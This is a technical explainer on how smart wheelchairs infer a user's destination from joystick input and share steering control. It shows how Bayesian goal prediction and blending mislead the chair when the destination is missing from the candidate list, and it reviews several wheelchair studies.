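# Smart wheelchairs when the user's destination is not on the list of candidate goals

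## How a smart wheelchair guesses where its user is going

A smart wheelchair is a powered wheelchair with sensors and a computer that does part of the driving. Engineers build these chairs from technology first developed for mobile robots, as Simpson, LoPresti and Hayashi explained in *The Smart Wheelchair Component System* (2004). The aim is to reduce the physical, perceptual and cognitive skills needed to drive. Some designs only stop the chair before it hits something. Others estimate where the user wants to go and help steer there. Many of these choose from a fixed list of places, such as a doorway, a desk or a charging point, which works well unless the user wants to go somewhere that isn't on the list.

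The intended users are people who find an ordinary powered chair hard or impossible to drive. *How many people would benefit from a smart wheelchair?* (Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper, 2008) attributes their difficulties to overlapping physical, perceptual and cognitive symptoms of conditions such as spinal cord injury. PMG's *EPW Control Device Survey* (2016), a British survey of people who drive electrically powered wheelchairs, gives some idea of the wider population. Multiple sclerosis was the most common diagnosis (28 percent), followed by cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. Nearly nine in ten respondents used the chair every day, for about nine hours a day on average, so even small irritations in steering add up.

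Clinicians surveyed in *Adequacy of power wheelchair control interfaces for persons with severe disabilities* (2000) estimated that 9 to 10 percent of trained patients find daily use of the chair extremely difficult or impossible. For steering and manoeuvring alone, the figure was 40 percent. These are clinicians' estimates, and old ones, but they suggest that steering is the main problem.

A joystick needs a hand that can hold a direction and correct it continuously. People without that control may press switches around the headrest with their head, or use a sip-and-puff tube, which turns sucking and blowing into commands. Both offer only a few distinct signals, so the user has to steer through a doorway with a series of separate corrections instead of a smooth curve. Argall, in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, described the limits as ones of bandwidth, duration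 and strength, and added that a tired user may gladly trade some precision for a device that takes less effort. Powered-wheelchair drivers often find doorways hard because the clearances are tight. If a computer could detect that the user was heading for the doorway, it could make the fine corrections. Few chairs that do this had reached the market when Argall wrote. She knew of four commercial efforts, of which two had ended and a third sold only to researchers.

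### From a push on the joystick to a belief

Most of the mathematics comes from research on robot arms, where the user steers a gripper towards one of several objects. It applies to wheelchairs with little change, because in both cases a person gives rough directional commands and a computer has to infer their goal. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) sets out the full method for an arm with a three-axis joystick.

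Guessing starts with a candidate goal set, the list of places (or, for a robotic arm, objects) that the system treats as the user's only possible goals. Jain and Argall assume that the list is discrete and "known at runtime", for example because a camera and recognition software have found the objects on the table. For a wheelchair in a room, the list might contain a doorway, a desk and a charging point.

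The software assigns a probability to each entry on the list. The set of these probabilities, which add up to one, is the belief. Jain and Argall start with equal probabilities because there is no evidence yet, so each place in the example gets a third.

Then the user pushes the joystick. To learn anything from the push, the software needs a model of how people steer, and the usual one allows for error:

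p(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of that input for that goal)

The left side is the probability that a person heading for a given goal would make this input. "Value" is how good the input is as a step towards that goal, often measured by how well the push lines up with the best route. The exponential makes good inputs more likely than poor ones without ruling the poor ones out. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the right side is scaled so that, for each goal, the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to one.

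β is the steering-accuracy parameter, which Jain and Argall call the rationality index. At β = 0, every input is equally likely whatever the goal, so a push gives no information about the goal. At a high β, the model assumes that people steer almost perfectly, so a small deviation from the route to the desk makes the desk seem a much less likely goal. Real users deviate for many reasons, including the limits of the control device, physical or cognitive impairment, and obstacles in the way. Jain and Argall therefore fitted β to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045. That figure depends on the scale they used for value, which they based on the angle between the user's command and an automatic controller's command.

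Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns the push into a new belief:

new belief in a goal = p(input | goal) × old belief in that goal ÷ the sum of the same product over every goal on the list

Suppose the push points straight at the doorway, the desk lies 60 degrees to one side, and the charging point lies 90 degrees off. Let the value of a push be the cosine of the angle between it and the direct line to the goal, which gives 1 for the doorway, 0.5 for the desk and 0 for the charging point. The table shows the resulting beliefs for two settings of β, assuming the chair hardly moves between pushes.

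| Candidate goal | Before any push | One push, β = 2 | Two pushes, β = 2 | One push, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Desk | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Charging point | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The same push can change the wheelchair's belief about the destination a lot or very little, depending on what the designer assumed about how the user steers. Repeated pushes also matter, because each update starts from the result of the last one.

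People also change their minds. Jain and Argall allow for this by assuming a 10 percent chance at every step that the user has switched goals, spread evenly over the other goals on the list. Without an allowance like this, many pushes in a row towards the doorway would make the desk's probability so low that the software would be slow to detect a change of plan.

A simpler predictor ignores the user's path so far and picks the nearest goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, called this "amnesic" prediction and pointed out that where the user came from is often a strong clue to where they are going. If a person has driven past the desk, the desk may still be the nearest goal, but it makes little sense to drive past it on the way there. For each goal, their alternative takes the path so far plus the best remaining path, and compares this with the best path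 the user could have taken from the start. If going to a goal would make the whole trip very wasteful, that goal is probably not the user's destination.

Once the chair starts to help, however, its path is partly the software's doing. If the software counts that path as evidence, its own turn towards a doorway will raise its estimate that the user wants to go there. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) identified this feedback loop in work on a robot arm and avoided it by estimating the user's goal from the user's inputs alone.

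### From the belief to a movement

One standard way to act on the belief is to pick the likeliest goal, compute a command that leads there, and mix this command with the user's. Dragan and Srinivasa gave the method its general form, policy blending, in their 2012 paper and then at greater length in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The formula is a weighted sum:

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command

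The assistance share, α, is the machine's proportion of the blended command. It runs from 0, where the user drives alone, to 1, where the machine does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), uses the same convention. If α is 0.7, the user commands no turn with the joystick, and the machine commands a left turn of 20 degrees per second towards the doorway, the chair turns left at 14 degrees per second.

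Dragan and Srinivasa argued that the machine's share of control should depend on confidence in its prediction. Assistance can range from timid, which adds little help even when confidence is high, to aggressive, which adds a lot even when confidence is low. They had eight people use a robot arm to grasp one of two objects. Aggressive help was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions split on easy ones. In the 2013 article, they add that the right share may also depend on the user. This matters for wheelchairs because, as Argall noted, users of assistive devices overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as they can.

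Jain and Argall specified this rule for a robotic arm. They measure confidence as the gap between the highest and second-highest probabilities in the belief. Below a gap of 0.3, the arm gives no help. Above 0.9, the assistance share reaches its ceiling of 0.7, and in between it grows with the gap. Under this rule, one push in the wheelchair example produces a gap of 0.42 when β is 2, enough for some help, but only 0.09 when β is 0.5, too small for any. So β affects how soon the wheelchair starts helping to steer, as well as what it predicts. Jain and Argall also warned that help towards the wrong goal could be worse than none.

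Dragan and Srinivasa proved that blending the user's commands with the machine's cannot keep the robot stuck in one place whatever the user does, except in contrived cases, such as when the machine's command always opposes the user's and exactly cancels it. Outside those cases, the user can always get moving again, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will get where they want to go.

The other standard way to act does not commit to a single goal. Javdani and colleagues choose the action that is best on average over all the goals, with the belief supplying the weights:

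expected cost of an action = sum over the list of (belief in a goal × cost of reaching that goal if the machine takes this action now)

The chair takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which in this example is travel time. Suppose the only possible goals are a doorway ahead to the left and a desk ahead to the right. Going left would mean 10 seconds to the doorway or 16 to the desk, going right would mean the reverse, and going straight on would mean 11 seconds to either. If both goals are equally likely, left and right each average 13 seconds, so the chair goes straight on. A system that blends the user's input with steering towards the most likely goal, and sets its share of control by the gap in probability between the top two goals, would give no help here because the gap is zero. If the probability of the doorway is 0.9, going left averages 10.6 seconds and is the better choice.

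An exact solution would also have to plan for everything the machine might later learn from the user's inputs, which is too much to compute. Javdani and colleagues take a shortcut by planning as if the goal will become known at the next step. As a side benefit, the machine never moves just to test the user's reaction.

In a comparison of the two approaches on a robot arm, people finished grasping tasks faster and with less input under the averaging method. But they tended to prefer the simpler blending, citing the loss of control under the averaging method.

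Inferring the user's goal and blending inputs both remain in wide use. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Of these, 32 blend inputs and 22 infer the user's intent or goal. The number of papers inferring intent or goals rose from one to seven a year over the period. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers.

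### The assumption that the goal is on the list

All of this assumes that the user's true goal is always one of the listed candidates, which is known as the closed-world assumption. Javdani and colleagues state it outright when they define their problem with a discrete set of possible goals, "one of which is the user's intended goal". Jain and Argall make the assumption implicitly by asking only which of the accessible goals the user is trying to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa allow a continuous set of goals, such as every point on a tabletop instead of three objects, but the robot must still have the set before it can make a prediction.

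The assumption that the user's destination is on the list enters at the division in Bayes' rule. The divisor is a sum over only the listed goals, so their probabilities always add up to one, and whatever the user does, none is left for any other place. The allowance for a change of mind doesn't alter this, because it moves probability only from one listed goal to another. The averaging method has the same limit. It can hedge between the doorway and the desk, but a place missing from the sum has no influence on the action.

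Farhadi and colleagues remark that probabilistic methods of this kind depend heavily on the accuracy of their models and their priors, the probabilities assigned before any evidence. The list of candidate goals is itself a very strong prior. Every place not on it starts with a probability of zero and stays there, because these methods update probabilities by multiplying them.

This does no harm on many trips, because people often do go through doorways and up to desks, and a short list of sensible places lets the software make a useful guess after a push or two. But suppose the user in the example wants to sit by the window, a little to one side of the doorway. The spot has no door frame or desk edge for a camera to recognise, and nobody has entered it by hand. It is an unlisted destination, a place the user wants to reach that is not in the candidate goal set, and the software will treat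 every push towards it as evidence about the doorway, the desk and the charging point.

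## What the calculation does when the destination is missing

How badly those pushes mislead the software depends on where the window is relative to the listed places. In a hypothetical example, the user pushes the joystick straight at the window. The doorway is 30 degrees to the left of that direction, the desk 60 degrees to the right and the charging point 120 degrees to the left. As in the earlier example, all three places start with equal probabilities, β is 2, the value of a push is the cosine of its angle to the goal, and the chair hardly moves between pushes, so the angles stay fixed.

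| Pushes at the window | Belief in the doorway | Belief in the desk | Belief in the charging point | Chair's heading, in degrees off the user's course, if the assistance share equals the belief in the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.025 | below 0.001 | 29.3 |

After five pushes the belief in the doorway is 0.975, although every push missed it by 30 degrees. A user who wanted the doorway and steered straight at it would have raised the belief to 0.79 after one push and above 0.999 after five. The belief therefore approaches certainty in both cases, only a little more slowly when it is wrong. If help toward the doorway starts once the belief passes 0.9, it starts after two pushes for the user who wants the doorway and after four for the user who wants the window.

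A push here means one reading of the joystick, so holding the stick in one position counts as many pushes. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), Zurek, Bobu and colleagues updated the belief twice a second on a simulated robot arm. At that rate, five pushes take two and a half seconds.

Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. While the angles stay fixed, the belief depends only on β multiplied by the number of pushes, so with β at 0.5 the belief in the doorway still reaches 0.975, but after 20 pushes instead of five. Allowing for the user to change their mind, as Jain and Argall do, helps slightly more, but the belief in the doorway levels off at about 0.95, which is high enough to trigger strong help under most rules.

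### Why the belief rises when nothing fits

Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with one another, so it doesn't measure how well any of them fits the user's pushes. We can measure that by comparing the actual pushes with pushes straight at each goal. If the user were heading for the doorway, a push 30 degrees off would be about 0.77 times as probable under the model as a push straight at it. Over five such pushes, the ratio falls to 0.26. The same comparison gives 0.007 for the desk and about 3 in 10 million for the charging point. The doorway therefore fits moderately well, and the other two goals hardly fit at all.

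The division then rescales these figures so they add up to one. The doorway's 0.26 becomes 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.007 + almost nothing), or 0.975. The doorway is a mediocre fit, but its probability is close to one because the other goals on the list fit worse.

The belief can rise even when the fit is far poorer than this. Suppose all three listed places are behind the user, with the doorway 120 degrees off the direction of travel, the desk 150 degrees off and the charging point directly behind. If the user were heading to the doorway, five pushes in this direction would be only about 3 ten-millionths as probable as five pushes straight at it. Yet the belief in the doorway is 0.97, almost the same as before, even though the user is driving away from it. This is because the other two places are even further off the direction of travel.

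The same cancellation occurs in a formula for robot arms in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The formula also scores an input by the cosine of its angle to the machine's proposed motion, but adds 1 to the cosine before multiplying by β. When β is 2, the added 1 makes every goal's score about 7.4 times larger. This shared factor cancels in the division, leaving the belief unchanged. Any other factor common to all the goals would cancel too, including one that made every score a thousand times smaller. Fu and colleagues make clear that a designer must therefore first make sure the true goal is in the set.

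Zurek and colleagues argued that this makes the belief a poor guide to how much help to give. When someone steers towards an unknown goal, their input is improbable under every known goal. But after normalisation (division by the sum over the list), one of those goals can still have a high probability, unless the input happens to be equally improbable under all of them. In their test, belief in a wrong goal quickly rose to 1.

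The software already computes a number that could serve as a warning, the divisor in Bayes' rule. This is the average probability of the user's push across the listed goals, weighted by the current belief. If it stays unusually low, the listed goals explain the user's steering poorly. But the divisor is used only for rescaling and is not stored.

More evidence makes matters worse, because the calculation becomes nearly certain of a wrong goal. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, states that when a finite list of candidates may omit the truth, the probability of the closest candidate tends to 1 as observations accumulate, and that of every other candidate tends to 0. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a related result for much larger sets of candidates. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is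 how much less probable a candidate makes the data than their true source does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. In the wheelchair example, the closest candidate is the listed goal whose direction agrees best, on average, with the user's pushes, but it may still be far from the truth.

The finite-list result assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same source, that one candidate is strictly closest, and that every candidate starts with a nonzero probability. Pushes from a moving chair don't meet the first condition, since the angles change as the chair moves and each push resembles the one before. So the result describes the example with fixed angles better than a trip across a room. Still, it shows that a system can't be relied on to detect a missing goal just by collecting more observations.

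Adding an entry called "somewhere else", under which every direction of push is equally probable, doesn't solve the problem in this example. Setting β = 2 allows for such noisy steering that a push 30 degrees off the doorway is still about 2.5 times as probable for a user heading there as for one pushing in a random direction. If all four entries start with equal probability, the doorway's probability reaches 0.96 after five such pushes. The extra entry would become more probable than the doorway only if the pushes missed the doorway by more than about 66 degrees. A designer could raise β so that a 30-degree miss counted as a poor fit, but the software would then also rule out the doorway for many users who want it but can't steer accurately.

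### From a wrong belief to a wrong turn

The belief does no harm until the chair acts on it. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, reported that assistive wheelchair researchers had widely adopted the blended command described earlier. The last column of the table shows its effect when the assistance share equals the belief in the doorway and the user's and machine's commands have the same length. After one push, the chair heads 19.5 degrees to the left of the user's course. After five, it heads 29 degrees to the left, almost exactly toward the doorway.

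A ceiling on the share reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Under Jain and Argall's rule, the gap between the doorway and the desk after five pushes is 0.95, enough for the maximum share of 0.7. The chair then heads 21 degrees off course, towards a point between the window and the doorway, where there may well be a wall. Trautman pointed out that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. When the goal is missing from the list, the two commands lead to different places, so this problem isn't limited to rare cases of planning around an obstacle.

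The user will notice the chair veering left and push to the right, say, 30 degrees to the right of the window. That push is 60 degrees from the doorway but only 30 from the desk, so it counts as evidence for the desk. Five of these pushes cancel the first five, leaving the doorway and the desk at about 0.5 each. A sixth makes the desk the most likely goal, and the machine starts to pull the chair past the window on the other side. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) identifies the underlying problem as runaway confidence, in which evidence for one goal keeps accumulating and takes longer and longer to undo.

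There is a steady course between these two mistakes. If the user pushes 15 degrees to the right of the window, the push is 45 degrees from both the doorway and the desk, and the balance between them stops changing. But a user aiming at the window would not find that angle, and it doesn't indicate where the user wants to go.

Fu and colleagues limited the damage a wrong belief about the goal could do with their robot arm. They capped the belief in any one goal at 0.95, and once the belief passed 0.8, they set the assistance share to only 0.1 so that the user could always override the machine. In the window example, the cap would make little difference, because the belief reaches 0.95 only at the fifth push and help would have started at the second. With the small share, the chair drifts only about 3 degrees off the user's course, but a user who does want the doorway also gets very little help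 with the steering.

### When help grows with nearness

A designer could instead base the amount of help on distance. The belief would still choose the goal, but the machine would take more control only as the chair approached it. Zurek and colleagues used a rule of this kind as the comparison method in their experiments, because it copes better with a missing goal than rules based on the belief. In terms of the machine's share, it is:

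assistance share = 1 − min(1, d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which the machine gives no help. If D is 3 metres, a user 4 metres from the doorway keeps full control, however confident the software is. This is an improvement over setting the machine's share of control by the software's confidence in its prediction.

The rule fails when the route to an unlisted destination passes close to a listed one. The assistance share is 0.33 at 2 metres from the doorway and 0.67 at 1 metre. If the chair is passing 1 metre from the doorway, with the doorway directly to its left, and the user pushes straight ahead, commands of equal length move the chair at 63 degrees to the left of the course the user asked for. The only sign that the user wants the doorway is that they came near it, which they can hardly avoid if they are heading for a window beside it.

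Zurek and colleagues saw this happen with their simulated arm. The path to the unlisted goal ran near a listed one, so the machine took control and moved the arm towards the listed goal, and the operator had to work against it. Reducing D would shrink the area where this can happen, but it would also delay help for people who do want the doorway and need help as they approach it.

Nearness to a goal can also raise the system's belief in that goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of the averaging method for robot arms. Within a set distance of a target, its formula penalizes time spent there less for that goal than for the others, so if the user stays close, probability shifts to that goal automatically. A person who stopped within that distance of the doorway to look out of the window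 would therefore raise the belief in the doorway, even though they were already where they wanted to be. However, the machine gives less help as it nears a likely target, to let the user adjust the final position. This is the opposite of giving the machine a share of control that rises with nearness, and it would leave someone near the doorway more room to steer away.

### Where full assistance can take the chair

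The averaging method never commits to a single goal, but it can still keep the user from reaching a destination that is missing from the list. Aronson and Short analysed the method with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to work out where a system with feedback will settle. They showed that if the machine has full authority in open space, the method drives the robot into the smallest convex region containing the listed goals and keeps it there. On a floor plan, this region is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins at the goals.

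The derivation is short if the cost of each goal is half the squared distance to it. The machine moves in whichever direction reduces the average cost fastest. With time in suitable units, this gives:

machine's velocity = belief-weighted average of the goal positions − chair's position

So at every moment the chair heads for the belief-weighted average of the goals, and it comes to rest there if the belief stops changing. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so this average always lies inside the region or on its edge.

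If one edge of the region is extended into a straight line across the floor, no listed goal lies beyond that line, so no weighted average of the goals does either. If the chair is beyond the line, its velocity carries it back towards the line and the gap shrinks towards zero. If the chair is on the line, its velocity can't carry it outward. The same is true of every edge, so a chair that starts outside the region closes in on it and a chair that starts inside can't leave. This holds for any weights, so the user can't get the chair out by changing the belief.

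Suppose three listed goals are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), in metres. The region is the triangle between them. The point (2, 2) isn't on the list, but the user can stop there if the belief is one third in each goal, because the weighted average of the goals is then (2, 2). To stop at (1, 4), the belief would have to be one sixth in each of the first two goals and two thirds in the third. These points are reachable in principle, but the user has to steer so as to produce the right mixture of probabilities, which is an unnatural way to drive.

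The point (5, 5) is not a weighted average of the three goals, because its coordinates add up to 10 and those of any such average add up to at most 6. If a user starts on the diagonal and keeps pushing towards (5, 5), the belief in (0, 0) soon falls close to zero and the other two goals are left with a half each. The chair moves to (3, 3) and stops there, 2.8 metres short. Further pushes in the same direction have no effect because they are at right angles to the lines to both remaining goals.

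The window may lie on either side of such an edge. Suppose the window, the doorway and the desk are all 4 metres from the chair, at the angles given earlier. The straight line from the doorway to the desk crosses the user's course 2.9 metres ahead, so the window is outside the region, and a chair under full assistance could only get within about a metre of it. Listed places are often spread around the walls of a room, so the region may cover much of the floor. The corners and stretches of wall that extend beyond the region are harder to reach, as is anything in the next room.

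The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there are no obstacles. A route around a table, for example, could take the chair outside the region. The second is that the value function, which gives the cost of reaching each goal from each position, is a simple one such as squared distance. A real wheelchair usually can't move sideways and might have to swing outside the region to turn. The third is that the user's commands affect the motion only by changing the belief. This departs furthest from the actual method, because Javdani and colleagues apply the user's velocity and the machine's velocity together, so a strong enough command from the user can carry the robot out of the region.

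### How much control the user needs to keep

Blending shows how strong that push has to be. Let the user's command and the machine's command have the same length, which can be set to 1, and let α be the assistance share. The user pushes straight in the direction they want to go, and the machine's command points at some angle to it. The chair's progress in the user's direction is:

progress = (1 − α) + α × cosine of the angle between the two commands

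The cosine is lowest, at −1, when the machine's command directly opposes the user's. Progress is then 1 − 2α. If α is below a half, the user holds more than half the authority and progress is positive, so the user can make headway in any direction, whatever the machine does. If α is exactly a half, a directly opposed command stops the chair. If α is above a half, it moves the chair in the opposite direction to the user's command.

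Even when the machine's share of the command is at Jain and Argall's ceiling of 0.7, the user still makes some progress as long as the machine's command is within about 115 degrees of their own. In the window example it is only 30 degrees off, so the chair moves forward but also drifts to the left. To hold a straight course, the user would have to cancel the machine's sideways pull, which is 0.7 × sin 30°, or 0.35. Their own share is only 0.3, so even pushing directly to the right isn't enough. They could hold the course only if the machine's share were two thirds or less.

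In the pass-by example, with D at 3 metres, the assistance share reaches a half when the chair is 1.5 metres from the doorway. Any closer, and the machine's pull towards the doorway is stronger than the user's hardest push away from it. The chair then keeps getting closer unless the user changes the prediction, for example by pushing towards the desk until it becomes the most likely goal. Otherwise, a route that should pass 1 metre from the doorway ends at the doorway.

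For many wheelchair users the limit is below one half, because they can't push the joystick far enough to match the machine's command. If a user can move the joystick only halfway, their command is half as long as the machine's, and the assistance share must stay below one third to guarantee that they can make progress in every direction. Aronson and Short (2024) found in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* that people can overcome assistance that pulls them away from their goal. Users with the weakest push are the least able to do this, although they have the most to gain from help with steering.

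## Two wheelchairs and the lists they work from

Whether a real chair's list would include the window depends on how the list was made. The designer may have written the list by hand, or software may have compiled it from the user's habits or from what the chair's sensors detect.

### Destinations learned from habit

In *Wheelchair Driver Assistance and Intention Prediction using POMDPs* (2007), Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake, working in Sydney, tried to predict a wheelchair user's destination across a whole building instead of within one room. They assumed that users typically have a known set of places they go each day, such as the bathroom, the kitchen or the television room. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case the destination.

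In *Intention Driven Assistive Wheelchair Navigation*, Taha, Valls Miró and Dissanayake coded the map by hand as a set of numbered locations with routes between them. The destinations come from a log of the user's movements. A room or open space where the user stays for a few minutes can become a destination, but an intersection can't. Only six of the map's 49 locations were destinations.

The software recognises five joystick readings: up, down, left, right and no input. A calibration estimates how often this user gives the wrong one, and this error rate serves the same purpose as β. At each location, the software updates its belief over the six destinations, picks a direction and drives the chair to the next location.

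The prediction was right on all 289 test trips, but Taha and colleagues had simulated those trips and built the model from them, which makes the result less impressive. They also described three drives on a real wheelchair, all with the same user. On one, the user gave only two joystick inputs and the chair did the rest of the driving.

If someone used this chair to go anywhere else, the software would treat each input as evidence for one of the six destinations. The risk is greatest in the mode for people who have difficulty with the joystick. In that mode, the software takes its starting belief from past trips and asks for input only if the likely destinations require different actions. The user can step in at any time, but this too only changes the software's belief about which of the six is the destination. A new place can join the list only after the user has gone there and stayed a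 while. The software would then have to solve the model again, which took about 10 hours for this map.

### A wheelchair that keeps several goals in play

The SmartWheeler, a commercial powered chair with added laser scanners, sonar and a 3D camera, also needs its list in advance. In *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues, including Javdani, gave it the averaging method that Javdani and others had developed for robot arms. The chair's candidate goals are positions on a map. They assume throughout that the set of places the user might want to reach is known, and they don't describe any way for the chair to find these places itself.

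The prediction part works out where each joystick command would take the chair and assigns that command a cost for every goal, based on the distance left to travel and the angle left to turn. A low cost plays the same role as a high value in Jain and Argall's method, and the belief is likewise computed with Bayes' rule. But the model treats the goal as fixed, so unlike theirs, it doesn't allow for the user changing their mind.

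A wheelchair user can often reach the same place by more than one route, for example by passing a table on either side. Ghorbel and colleagues therefore added intermediate targets along the possible routes. When predicting the goal, the software considers all the routes but gives the shorter ones more weight, so taking the longer way round a table counts less against the user's true goal. When choosing how to help, it uses only the shortest route.

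The assistance part then picks the action with the lowest cost, averaged over the goals as before. But the cost has an additional term:

cost of an action = expected cost of the rest of the trip + (difference between the action and the user's command)²

The second term penalises the machine for departing from what the user asked for. Its effect is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose the belief in the doorway is close to one, and each unit of speed towards the doorway reduces the expected cost by a fixed amount, k. Ignore the fact that a wheelchair has to turn before it can move sideways. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives:

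machine's action = user's command + (k ÷ 2) × a step of length 1 towards the doorway

So the chair follows the joystick, plus a nudge towards the doorway. If the belief is split among several goals, the nudge is the average of the nudges towards each goal, weighted by the belief in that goal.

A user who wants to reach the window pushes the joystick straight toward it, with the doorway 30 degrees to the left. If k is 1 and the push has length 1, the chair heads 10 degrees off course, compared with 21 degrees under blending at a share of 0.7. If the user can move the joystick only halfway, the error rises to 15 degrees, because the nudge stays the same size while the push shrinks. In both cases the user can cancel the drift by steering slightly to the right. A larger k, which depends on parameters the designer sets, would make this harder. The user can also stop at the window, because in its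 standard mode the chair stops when there is no joystick input.

### What the chair does when its goals are wrong

Ghorbel and colleagues came closest to testing a missing goal, in a demonstration with four goals. At first all four were reachable, and the chair helped a user who was turning right towards one of them. They then moved two goals to places with no accessible path, and the chair helped the user towards the nearest goal instead. When all four were unreachable, the user could drive freely with only collision avoidance on.

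In the last of these results, the chair stopped helping, which is the right behaviour for an unlisted destination. But it stopped because there was no path to any goal, not because of the user's steering. In a room with an open doorway and an accessible desk, both goals stay on the list however badly they fit the user's pushes. The second result suggests that the chair would then help towards one of them anyway, because it still found a goal to help towards after two of the four had dropped out.

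Ghorbel and colleagues also built a mode in which the user can add a missing destination by placing a goal on the map, and the chair drives there. Three people tried it. They drove by hand for about 50 metres around the laboratory, then placed a goal inside a workshop, and the chair took them there through a narrow door without a collision. This would work for the window too, if the user can operate the map. For someone who drives with head switches or a sip-and-puff tube, operating the map may be as hard as steering.

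### What the user study measured

The main study compared the collaborative controller with an ordinary joystick. The eight participants came from the university community, and none had used the chair before. Half had trained with the controller and half with the joystick. Each participant then did ten tasks from the Wheelchair Skills Test, a standard set of manoeuvres, in both modes. The tasks included driving 10 metres in a straight line among pedestrians, reversing for 3 metres, turning 180 degrees, parking 20 centimetres from a table or wall, and going through a door 1 metre wide. Participants answered addition questions as they drove, to show how much attention the driving left them.

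| Average over the eight participants | Joystick only | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2.25 | 0 |
| Fastest possible time as a percentage of time taken | 41.1 | 36.8 |
| Addition questions answered per minute | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Percentage of driving time spent on the questions | 87.8 | 94.6 |
| Irregularity of steering (entropy, percent) | 52.5 | 48.3 |

All eight participants answered more questions per minute with the collaborative controller, though for some the gain was tiny. Seven drove more slowly. Participants rated the collaborative mode as safer but mildly preferred the joystick alone, mainly because it was faster. Some also asked for the chair to communicate its plans, especially when it chose a goal or direction different from theirs.

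The collision result is the most striking, but it may have little to do with goal prediction. The collaborative mode included a separate emergency module that simulates the current command a short way ahead and slows the chair before it hits something, regardless of the goal. Ghorbel and colleagues didn't test that module by itself, so the study can't show how much goal prediction added.

No reported trial had an unlisted destination. Several of the tasks, such as the turns, had no destination in the usual sense. In the demonstration with four goals, the researchers asked the user to drive to one listed goal at a time. They reported that the chair could predict the goal correctly, but gave no success rate. The participants could also push a joystick accurately, so the study can't show how well the chair would predict the goal for someone with a weak or shaky hand, or how well that person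 could override the prediction.

### Goals the chair finds for itself

In Chicago, Derry and Argall wanted a chair that could work in a building it had never been in. In *A Probabilistic Representation of User Intent for Assistive Robots*, they proposed a way to predict the user's goal without a prior map or training on the individual user. The goals would be things the chair could perceive, such as doorways, tables to dock at and ramps for boarding a vehicle.

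To connect these goals to the user's steering, the software draws a Voronoi graph of the free space. The lines of this graph run midway between the nearest obstacles and meet at nodes that are equally far from three of them. Roughly speaking, the nodes are the points where a driver has to choose which way to go. The software adds the perceived goals to the graph and then does three things:

1. It measures how sharply the user is turning.
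2. It compares this with how expert drivers turned when heading for a point at the same distance and angle, which gives a probability for each nearby node.
3. It gives each goal the probability of the first node on the shortest route to it.

Two goals beyond the same node get the same probability until their routes divide. A user heading for the window through that node would raise the probability of both.

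Five people tested the method in a simulated laboratory, with 12 trials each. The researchers had placed two goals in doorways and two at desks, so the test covered the prediction of goals but not their detection. They reported that the estimate frequently matched the true goal but gave no rate. Even when the destination was on the list, the estimate did poorly if users didn't take the shortest route. It also went wrong near the nodes, because users couldn't see these points and didn't steer precisely through them.

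### How well the detectors worked

The detectors were tested separately. Derry and Argall, in *Automated Doorway Detection for Assistive Shared-Control Wheelchairs* (2013), used a Kinect, a cheap depth camera made for video games. Their software finds flat walls in the depth data and scans a horizontal stripe of each wall for gaps between 82 and 164 centimetres wide. If a gap is also empty from the floor to door height, the software records an open doorway, with its position, width and direction. It ignores closed doors because a chair without a robotic arm can't open them.

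The tests covered five doorway arrangements from various distances and angles, with 15 camera frames for each position. The results add up to 321 of 345 possible detections, or 93 percent, with eight false detections. The software found nearly every doorway when seen straight on, but at 60 degrees to one side and a distance of 4.2 metres, it found the doorway in only 9 of 15 frames. The useful range was about 1.5 to 4.2 metres.

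Jain and Argall, in *Automated Perception of Safe Docking Locations with Alignment Information for Assistive Wheelchairs* (2014), did the same for tables and desks. Their software looks for horizontal surfaces at least 71 centimetres above the floor and classes each as rectangular or circular. It then slides an imaginary box along under the edge to find where the wheelchair fits. A second method, meant for restaurants and dinner tables, looks for plates, bowls and mugs, on the assumption that people want to sit in front of them.

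The tests used a table, a desk, a workbench and a round table, some with chairs or objects in the way. The software found 305 of 350 safe docking places, or 87 percent, and marked ten unsafe ones as safe. That count leaves out places on the far side of a table that the camera couldn't see, which the software treats as free until it has evidence otherwise. Jain and Argall considered this a small risk because the chair would get a better view as it approached. Neither these tests nor the simulation included a ramp detector.

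### From a detected door to an active goal

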